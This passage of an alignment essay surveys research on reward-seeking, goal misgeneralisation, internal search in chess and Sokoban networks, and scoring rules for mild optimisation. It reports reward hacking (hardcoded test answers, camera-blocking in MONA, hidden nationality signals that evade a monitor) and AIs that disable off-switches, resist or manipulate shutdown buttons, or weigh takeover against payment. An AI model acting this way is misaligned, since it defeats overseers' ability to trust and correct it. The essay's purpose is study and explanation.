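His example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. When the person presses the button, the computations active in the network are about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. But nothing in its history has strengthened computations aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. It may even avoid it, if it predicts that pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer puts rubbish away. (The realistic agent of Everitt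 and colleagues left its score alone for the same reason.)

Turner argues that when training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward in training. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

*The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim* (Halberstadt, 2021) applies a similar argument to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict how texts continue. A planner that scored actions by how much they improved its predictions might hack the internet and make every page identical. Halberstadt thinks even a superhuman GPT-3 would be unlikely to do this, although it would probably know how. A clumsy attempt at hacking wouldn't improve any predictions, so training would have no small first step to reinforce. He accepts that such a system might still have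 other goals that happened to help with prediction in the past.

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without learning a model of the environment. His argument also doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. Language models are another difficult case. They are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022, and he has since become less sceptical that such a model could come to seek reward.

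Language models sometimes pass programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code. A model would do this whether it had learned to aim at passing tests, at looking successful or at the reward itself, so the behavior doesn't settle which aim it learned, although some people think it does. An experimenter who wants to tell these aims apart needs a situation in which they lead to different actions.

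### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such situations out of video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

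During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin, but it still jumped over the obstacles and reached the end, whereas an agent that had lost its skill would have died or got stuck. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new environment but acts as if pursuing a different reward.

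Unlike in reward hacking, the score in CoinRun was right, and the agent did badly by it.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned from the original levels, kept learning on the test levels without reward information, and went for the coin.

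In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. After training, it faced a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to call this a mistake, since the training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow objects and seeking lines.

In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

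Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with a method that uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the actor. If the agent's real scoring rule is "get to the right-hand end" and the network contains that rule, the critic is the most likely place to find it, because it is the closest thing in the system to a score. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

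The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had been following the critic, the agent would have stopped there. But it walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An engineer who had used the critic to infer the agent's goal would have made a wrong prediction, and editing the critic after training would not have changed the agent's moves.

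The experiments separate skill from goal, but only in behaviour. "Keep moving right" could be a habit that involves no search or stored objective, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate inner optimisation.

### Measuring goal-directedness

There is a risk of seeing goals in any behaviour that looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues reduce it with a measure, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. The *agent* explanation is that the path results from pursuing some reward function *R*. The *device* explanation is that it results from some fixed rule *d* for what to do in each place, with no purpose connecting the moves. Each explanation averages over its possibilities, weighted by their prior probabilities η:

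$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d)$$

Suppose a robot in a maze of 100 squares makes ten moves, all on the shortest route to one corner. Under the device explanation, nothing links one move to the next, so each of the four directions has probability 1/4 on each new square. The path has probability (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. Under the agent explanation, the corner has a 1 in 100 chance of being the goal. If a robot with that goal takes the correct direction 90% of the time, the path has probability 0.9^10/100, or about 0.0035. The agent explanation makes the path about 3,700 times as likely.

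Langosco and colleagues did this kind of calculation for four types of path in a small grid, where each accessible square was a possible goal. The middle columns show the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
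| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after a change of starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old position, the gap between the explanations is 15.9. From even odds, that makes an agent about *e*^15.9, or eight million, times as likely as a device. For the path that gets stuck, the gap is about 3 in the other direction, which leaves a probability of roughly 5%. (The published figure of 6.7% presumably comes from unrounded numbers.)

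The measure doesn't depend on whether the agent achieves what its designers wanted, so the path to the wrong place counts as goal-directed just as clearly as the path to the right one. The measure separates goal-directedness from ability less well. A robot that tries to reach the corner but keeps taking wrong turns would look like a device, because the agent explanation assumes a fairly competent agent.

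The measure also needs a list of possible goals. Such a list is easy to write for a small grid, but Langosco and colleagues say that useful prior probabilities over goals are generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Because the measure uses only the agent's path, it can't show whether the agent stores a goal anywhere.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

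Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it searches. Chess is a convenient test case because people know what search in chess looks like. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that plays strong chess without an external search program. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, is about as strong, with a rating of over 2,600 on the website Lichess when it plays without such a program.

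Such results show that strong play doesn't need a separate search program at the time of the move, but search still contributed to training. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches, and Leela learned from the results of earlier searches, much as AlphaGo Zero did. The networks might also have learned to search internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network considers future moves. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a winning first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. The network keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square's values at a time.

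The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, copied the network's internal values for one square from the second run into the first, and measured how much the log odds of the correct first move fell. The square where the *third* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its values in one of the later layers typically lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's target, the largest drop from any single square averaged 0.55.

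Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A single number, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, controls that connection. When they set it to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal values, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

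This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, but weaker evidence that it has a scoring rule. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would require a score.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose if each layer were its last. They found that the middle layers often solve a puzzle that the full network gets wrong, and they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The network's look-ahead seemed to work normally on them, but in 68.3% of cases the late layers replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, with a quieter one.

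Leela's network has a second output that predicts who will win. When Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the position after each move, it scored the correct move higher than the one the network chose in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. Ng's verification test counts these as search errors because the better move has the higher score, but the network had already found that move and then dropped it. The test assumes that a system plays the highest-scoring move it finds, which this network doesn't do.

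The training score didn't cause these failures either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. They think the late layers learned a preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. When they shifted the network's internal values away from one such preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had previously missed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved. These results support their explanation, though they tested the cause in only one network and can't yet describe the mechanism precisely.

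This policy's choice of move depends partly on look-ahead and partly on a preference for safety, and the two are mixed together in the same layers. The output that predicts the winner therefore shouldn't be treated as the policy's scoring rule. In the full engine, which adds a search program to the network, the predicted winner does influence the move, and with enough search the engine recovers forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar overrides in language models, where the correct answer is readable in the middle layers but the late layers replace it, for instance when the prompt contains false examples.

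### Plans in Sokoban

Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, offer the clearest evidence of internal planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that one well-studied network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it processes the first image ten times before moving. The network learned to use this extra computation without a planner or a model of the game in its code.

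*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a probe can predict from the network's internal values which way it will push each box. When the researchers changed those values to indicate a different direction, the network pushed the boxes that way, so it does use this plan. In one level, it revised its initial plan for a box. But the researchers found no sign that it holds several plans at once, and no mechanism for choosing between them, such as comparing their values. They describe their evidence that the network represents a plan as strong and their evidence for search as very limited.

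Later work examined the planning in more detail. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies parts of the network that represent the tendency to move in a given direction in the short or long term, and describes how the network builds its plan from them. It also notes an earlier suggestion that the network searches from both ends of the plan at once. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but leaves open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

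An engineer could therefore change what this network does by editing its plan, one box at a time. This is much less convenient than editing a goal, because she would have to work out the new plan herself if she wanted the boxes on different squares. Nobody has found a score that she could edit to make the network plan for those squares, though one may still exist in a form that simple probes miss.

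### Retargeting the search

Wentworth has proposed that researchers use interpretability tools to look for a general-purpose search inside a trained network. If they find one, they would work out how the network represents the search's target and overwrite it with the target they want. They could then change the target without changing the search, as Mickey can by replacing U in his original program. This would deal with inner alignment but not outer alignment, since somebody would still have to specify a good target.

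One objection is that a system may use search as a subroutine while its goals are in another part of the network. For example, a household robot's network might contain a route planner and a separate part that chooses destinations, such as the kitchen, the charging point or the cauldron. If an engineer finds the planner and fixes its destination at the cauldron, the robot can walk only to the cauldron, but the part that chooses destinations and its criteria for choosing them are unchanged.

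Wentworth proposes changing only the outermost use of the search. A good planner breaks a problem into smaller problems and calls itself on each, so the engineer should set the overall goal and let the system choose its own subgoals. This would work in a network where a single search sits at the top and everything else serves it, but if the top level is a collection of habits that occasionally uses search, there is no overall goal to replace.

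Another objection is that an efficient search relies on heuristics suited to its goal, so changing only the goal would leave it with the wrong heuristics. Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives an estimate of the distance to any destination. Critics expect networks to be more specialised, with most of the computation going into generating the plans to be considered. The chess and Sokoban results fit the critics' view somewhat better, but each of those networks was trained on a single game with a fixed goal, so training did little to favour a replaceable one.

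Language models train on many tasks, and people retarget them every day by changing the prompt. In best-of-*n* sampling with an external grader, an engineer can change what the system selects for by swapping the grader, as users of AlphaEvolve do with its evaluator. Supporters of retargeting see these examples as a sign that future systems may come with a replaceable target, so nobody would have to search the network for one.

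The critics accept this for present systems. They reply that if it stayed true of far more capable ones, alignment would have turned out to be easy, and retargeting is meant for the case in which alignment is hard. A prompt is an input to a trained policy, and training determines how the policy responds to it, just as training determined how the CoinRun agent responded to a coin. An external grader gives firmer control because it stays outside the network, and the engineer can read its code or test it separately. But it can choose only among the answers the network proposes, so changing the grader can't recover answers the network learned to leave out.

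## Writing a score that gives a reason to stop

Engineers who write the score themselves can try to make stopping the highest-scoring action. The broom stays a maximiser, and only its scoring rule changes.

Mickey's score gives the broom little reason to stop, even though it is capped at 1 and a second cauldronful earns nothing. In the transcript that MIRI published, Soares contrasts it with a score of one point per bucket, which would plainly reward overfilling. But under Mickey's score, the broom's *expected* score is the chance that the cauldron is full, and another pail can nearly always raise that chance. At 99.9%, Soares's broom fetches more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Mickey wanted a broom that would not try too hard, and Soares calls the problem of defining this *mild optimization*.

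### Endless effort for a bounded score

Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and puts the chance that it is full at 0.99. It can now check the level and top it up, and each check halves the remaining doubt. After *k* checks, the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{0.01}{2^k}$$

The first check raises the score from 0.99 to 0.995, the second to 0.9975, and the tenth to about 0.99999. The gain from the next check is never zero, so a broom that pays nothing for checking never stops. (A program that stores the probability as an ordinary 64-bit number would stop seeing gains after fewer than fifty checks, because of rounding. One that stores the doubt instead could go on for about a thousand.)

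Real checks may lose their value sooner, because rereading a gauge doesn't settle whether it is broken. But the broom could still keep working by building a second gauge, and then something to test both.

Lowering the maximum score doesn't give the broom a reason to stop. If a full cauldron scored 0.01 instead of 1, every expected score would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of actions would stay the same. Near-certainty that the cauldron is full doesn't give it a reason to stop either. Expected score is linear in probability, so going from 0.998 to 0.999 adds as much as going from 0.500 to 0.501.

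### Charging for effort

Mickey could subtract a cost *c* for each check. The broom then makes the *k*th check only if 0.01/2^*k* is greater than *c*.

| Cost of a check | Checks made | Chance of a full cauldron at the end | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.99875 | 0.003 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 0.9999988 | 0.000013 |

With a penalty of *c* = 0.001 per check, the third check adds 0.00125 and is worth making, but the fourth adds only 0.000625 and is not. If *c* measures the electricity or time a check uses, a more efficient machine will have a lower *c*. A system that stops because of this penalty will therefore stop later as it becomes more efficient, even though a full cauldron is worth the same as before. A designer who saw the broom stop after three checks on an old computer would learn little about how it behaves on a new one.

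The number of checks rises only from 3 to 13 when the penalty for each check falls a thousandfold, because each check halves the remaining doubt. If successive checks cut the original doubt to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the same change in penalty would take the broom from 2 checks to 99. With more informative checks, the broom would stop sooner. If each one removed nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the broom would check only once at a penalty of 0.001.

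Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to thinking itself in their work on metareasoning around 1990. They treat a computation as an action, with a value that depends on whether it improves the system's choice:

$$\text{net value} = \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the action chosen afterwards}] - \text{value of the action chosen now} - \text{cost of the delay}$$

Suppose the broom knows two routes to the well, which it currently scores at 0.90 and 0.80. A computation has a 10% chance of showing that the second route should score 0.95, which is 0.05 better than the first. Before counting the delay, running the computation raises the expected score by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the broom should run it if the delay lowers the score by less than that. A computation that cannot change the choice of route does not raise the expected score, however much the broom would learn from it.

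This is a better stopping rule than a fixed number of computations, but working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald's practical methods look only one computation ahead, which can stop the system too early when two computations are useful only together. The rule also has the same weakness as the penalty per check, since each computation causes less delay on a faster computer.

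Mickey could avoid this weakness by having the score deduct a fixed 0.001 per check, regardless of the resources a check actually uses. The broom would then make three checks on any computer, as long as the checks did not change. But he would have to define what counts as a check. If enchanting a second broom counts as one action, the broom could get any amount of work done for a single deduction.

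A fixed penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the reward for extra work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a small grid game in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game ended when a camera saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then got both boxes into the hole. The second point could offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so a penalty meant to make the agent finish quickly did not prevent the longer plan.

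### Deadlines and tiring

A deadline limits the period in which the broom's actions can affect its score. Mickey might score the broom 1 if the cauldron is full at noon and 0 otherwise, so the broom has no reason to plan for the afternoon. Before noon, though, it has as much reason to raise the probability that the cauldron is full as it would without a deadline, and a faster broom can carry more pails in that time.

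After noon, every action has the same expected score, so the score gives the broom no reason either to work or to stop, and what it does depends on how its program breaks ties. A tiny penalty for each action would make doing nothing score highest, but it wouldn't undo what the broom had already started. If the broom had diverted a stream through the workshop at 11.55 to make sure the cauldron was full, the water would keep running all afternoon.

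Programmed tiring is a penalty that grows with use. If the penalty doubles with each check, a broom whose first check has a penalty of 0.001 makes 2 checks, and one whose first check has a penalty of 0.000001 makes 7. Without tiring, they made 3 and 13, so tiring reduces the effect of greater efficiency but doesn't remove it. Tiring also requires a counter that the broom cannot escape. When Mickey chops up the broom in *Fantasia*, the splinters grow into new brooms, and if each kept its own count, they would all start from zero.

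### Stop buttons and subprocesses

Another approach is to make the score depend on an instruction to stop. In MIRI's transcript, Soares considers a score that gives 1 for a full cauldron while a suspend button is off, and 1 for being suspended while it is on. The broom then has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If filling the cauldron can earn an expected score of only 0.999 and suspension is certain to work, the broom does best by getting somebody to press the button. If suspension is less certain than filling the cauldron, it does best by keeping people away from the button.

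Designers could cancel this incentive by adding a correction, θ, to the score for suspension. The correction equals the best expected score from filling minus the best expected score from being suspended. In the example, θ is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, and the broom gains nothing by influencing the button. But Soares explains that this is equivalent to giving a button press a probability of zero. The broom would readily approve a software update that deleted the button's code, or build a helper that ignored the button. Soares also wanted the broom to have a reason to keep the button working, but in 2017 he knew of no way to do this while keeping the broom indifferent to whether anyone pressed it.

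Soares warns that even a system with a limited task may contain subprocesses that maximise other things, such as memory usage. Suppose Mickey's program includes a routine that maximises free memory. The routine's score doesn't depend on whether the cauldron is full, so it has no reason to stop when the broom does. It might even delete the record that the cauldron is full, which would make the broom start again. A penalty or deadline in the broom's own score wouldn't prevent this, so designers would have to check the objective of every part that searches.

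### Short horizons

A broom that considers only its next reward has no reason to bar the door now so that it can pour undisturbed later. Ordinary reinforcement learning does give it such a reason, because it trains an agent to maximise the reward for its present action plus the rewards it can expect afterwards:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

Here *s* is the situation at each step, *a* is the action, and γ discounts later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, replace this with a score for the present step alone:

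$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the first term of the score is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to take steps that help later, but training encourages those steps only if the overseer expects them to be useful.

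In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better code. The model was already good at these problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer. They think this affected what it learned, so the result may not transfer directly to ordinary coding models.

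In another experiment, the model first summarised an invented loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the researchers changed the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

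The approval has to come from foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues varied the loan experiment by basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the decision-maker read the summary, the hidden signals came back. The approval doesn't have to be very accurate. In the grid game, agents with noisy approval could still do the task without blocking the camera, although they needed a somewhat longer horizon when there was more noise.

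MONA also keeps an agent from learning a brilliant plan that its overseer cannot appreciate in advance, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. It does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. MONA removes one training pressure towards long-term plans, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network will have none.

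A short horizon limits what the broom prepares for, but doesn't give it a reason to stop. If another pail immediately raises the chance of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9995, a one-step maximiser will pour it. It stops only if the overseer's approval for more pouring is negative enough to outweigh that gain. MONA therefore moves much of the decision about stopping from the agent to the overseer, which is useful if the overseer can tell when the job is done.

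### Penalties for side effects

Mickey minds the flood more than the effort, so he could charge for changes to the world instead. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write such a score as

$$U = u - \mu R$$

The task score is *u*, the system's effect on the world is *R*, and μ sets how much *R* counts against *u*. Under the proposal, *u* should have a maximum that is fairly easy to approach and *R* should have no maximum, so that no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous impact. A spam filter scored this way would have a reason not to shut down the internet, even though doing so would stop the spam.

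*R* is hard to define because every action changes the positions of countless atoms. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still call a formal definition elusive. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the system is turned on with the world in which it was never successfully turned on. One of their measures uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. With this measure, *R* is the largest difference that turning the system on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that a system could not take over the world without affecting some of these facts.

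Someone also has to choose μ. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with μ so high that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system does something useful, but warn that the next thing it does may already be dangerous. The invented numbers below show how this could happen. In the third column, filling the cauldron has little effect on the world. In the fourth, news of a working magic broom spreads everywhere, so filling the cauldron once has nearly as large an effect as a flood.

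| Action | Chance of a full cauldron (*u*) | *R* if nobody hears of it | *R* if everybody hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill to the brim | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.99 |
| Pour without end | 0.999 | 5 | 5 |

If nobody hears of the broom, it fills the cauldron and stops for any μ between about 0.002 and 4.95, and Mickey would almost certainly choose a value in that range. If everybody hears of it, the broom does nothing when μ is above about 0.2 and never stops pouring when μ is below that, so no value of μ makes it fill the cauldron and stop.

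Designers may therefore have to exempt the effects they want. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, two systems aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One works out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each measures its impact as if the other were switched off. A laser with only one correct coordinate misses, so each system counts its own impact as low, even though together they save the Earth. The scheme fails if the systems can move around and see each other running. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that many low-impact systems could together have a large effect.

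### Preserving the ability to do other things

*Attainable utility preservation* avoids listing facts about the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. They give it a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which can be random. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it could expect under *R*ᵢ if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty is

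$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

For example, suppose the broom could earn 10 points by keeping the floor dry and 10 by tidying the shelves. Endless pouring cuts these to 2 and 9. The penalty is 8 + 1 = 9, and dividing by the original total of 20 gives 0.45. Multiplying by a λ of 0.67, the default Turner and colleagues used, gives a loss of about 0.30, so pouring scores 0.70. Filling to the brim might cut the two amounts only to 9.8 and 9.9. It then loses 0.01 and scores 0.98, more than pouring.

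The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner where it would get stuck, bumping into a person, or disabling its off-switch. It also had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without then putting it back, and not block a pallet on its way to someone.

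| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Full method, with a model of the world | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Same penalty, learned without a model | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Penalty compared with never having acted | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
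| Penalty compared with the starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |

An agent penalized for any difference from the world in which it never acted has a reason to keep going after its task is done and undo its work. In the vase example, the vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent rescues it, collects its reward, and puts it back on the belt to break. A broom with this penalty might fill the cauldron, collect its point, and empty the cauldron again. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the *current* situation.

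That comparison can miss delayed effects. In the off-switch world, the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point per step for staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1 point, even though the real choice is between 250 points and shutdown. The version with a model passed because it predicted what would happen if the agent kept doing nothing for several steps.

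Too large a penalty can also keep the agent from finishing. Reaching the goal ended the game, which reduced every auxiliary Q to zero and made the scaled penalty equal to 1, so the agent scored 1 − λ for finishing. When λ was above 1, that score was negative and the agent never went to the goal.

These are good results for a penalty built from random goals, and in the crate world as few as five goals were enough. But the worlds were tiny, and the version that passed every test had a perfect model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ according to observed failures, because the original method has no principled way to choose λ.

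A side-effect penalty is better at limiting damage than at making a system stop. Looking into the cauldron again changes almost nothing else, so it incurs almost no penalty, and the broom could keep looking forever. That may be acceptable if it only looks. But if it needs more brooms or computers to become more certain, acquiring them would change what it could achieve, so the penalty should apply.

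### Target ranges

Mickey's score ranks a flooded workshop no lower than a full cauldron because it has no penalty for too much water. A target range adds that penalty. Living things also have to keep their temperature and blood sugar within limits, and a body that maximised either one would die.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can follow such a score. In their simplest game, a quantity *H* has a target *H*\*. The model chooses how much to add at each turn, and a random change then moves the quantity up or down. Adding *a* units earns

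$$a - \begin{cases} 10\,|H - H^*| & \text{if } |H - H^*| > 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The game showed the parts of this reward separately. Each additional unit inside the range earns a point, but being 11 units above the target subtracts 110 points.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, each with its own target, both models often did well for a while and then drove one quantity far too high. By turn 99 of one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units a turn to a quantity that was 10,984 above its target. The formula awarded 325 points for adding those units and deducted 109,840 for being that far above the target. In another run, it kept both quantities near their targets for about forty turns before overshooting.

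The scoring rule gave the most reward to the action the designers wanted, so the rule was not at fault. Both models are trained policies that received the score as text, and nothing in their code forced them to maximise it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't claim to know the mechanism, but they suggest that the models may have copied patterns from their own earlier answers or defaulted to treating more as better.

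The evidence is limited to two small models from 2024, with ten runs of 100 turns for each model in each game. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out the failures by hand and give no overall failure rate, so the experiment shows that the failure happens but not how often. It also gives little evidence about newer models.

For a true maximiser, a range removes the reason to add more water but not the reason to seek more certainty. If the broom scores 1 when the water level is within the range and 0 when it isn't, its expected score is the probability that the level is within the range. It could keep measuring and correcting the level indefinitely, just as it kept checking whether the cauldron was full.

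### Diminishing returns to resources

When a goal has no natural upper limit, a score can make each additional unit worth less than the last. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tested this by letting models divide up to ten units a turn between two totals, with the reward for each total growing logarithmically. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku settled into giving everything to the first total. By the last turn, the totals were 1,066 and 154, and the next ten units earned about 0.9 points in the first total but would have earned 6.3 in the second. A hint in the prompt to balance the two helped but did not eliminate the failure.

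Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that money, computing power and other resources have diminishing value for them. Its aim is to make a system with bad goals prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over. The ideal it recommends is the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where *w* is the system's wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With α at 0.01 and *w* in dollars, $40 for certain is worth 0.33, while an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.32.

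Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing unlimited resources and will otherwise end up with nothing. Unlimited wealth is worth 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5. People offer it *x* dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which means that *x* must be more than about $393. A system that valued wealth in proportion to its amount would demand most of the universe. Forethought calculates that at a discount rate of 10% a year, the smaller offer comes to about ten cents a day.

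Greater risk aversion can make a system less safe. If α were 1, even $10 would be worth almost 1, so the system would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01, it would cooperate. A deal is still possible at much lower values of α. At one millionth, the necessary offer is about $3.9 million, which Forethought thinks could be worth paying for the work of a very powerful system.

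The proposal works only if the system considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident of success to take any deal, and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. Training for risk aversion might also conflict with training for good goals. Many worthwhile aims, such as solving a large research problem, need a lot of resources, so a system that cared about such an aim would have reason to want more.

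Diminishing utility could make an AI more likely to finish its task and then use up the world's resources making sure, although one reader of the Forethought newsletter commented that it is also necessary to prevent this. Suppose the broom's score is the chance of a full cauldron plus the utility of its remaining money, with α at 0.01. It has $10,000, and each check costs $1,000 and halves its doubt that the cauldron is full, which starts at 0.01. Money beyond the first thousand dollars is almost worthless to the broom, so it spends $8,000 on eight checks. A broom that valued every dollar at 0.0001 would not pay for any.

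In reply to another comment, one of the proposal's authors pointed out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility. This helps a system that has to make consistent choices, but it also means that expected score is still linear in probability. A score can make the second million dollars worth less than the first, but each extra thousandth of probability of getting the money still adds the same amount to the expected score, even when success is almost certain. To make the last thousandth worth less than the others, the designer has to change how the system selects among the actions it has scored.

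## Selection rules that stop short of the maximum

A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set threshold and ignores how far above the threshold it scores, so it has no reason to keep checking a full cauldron. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s for the way people choose when they can't compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide on a price and take the first offer that reaches it.

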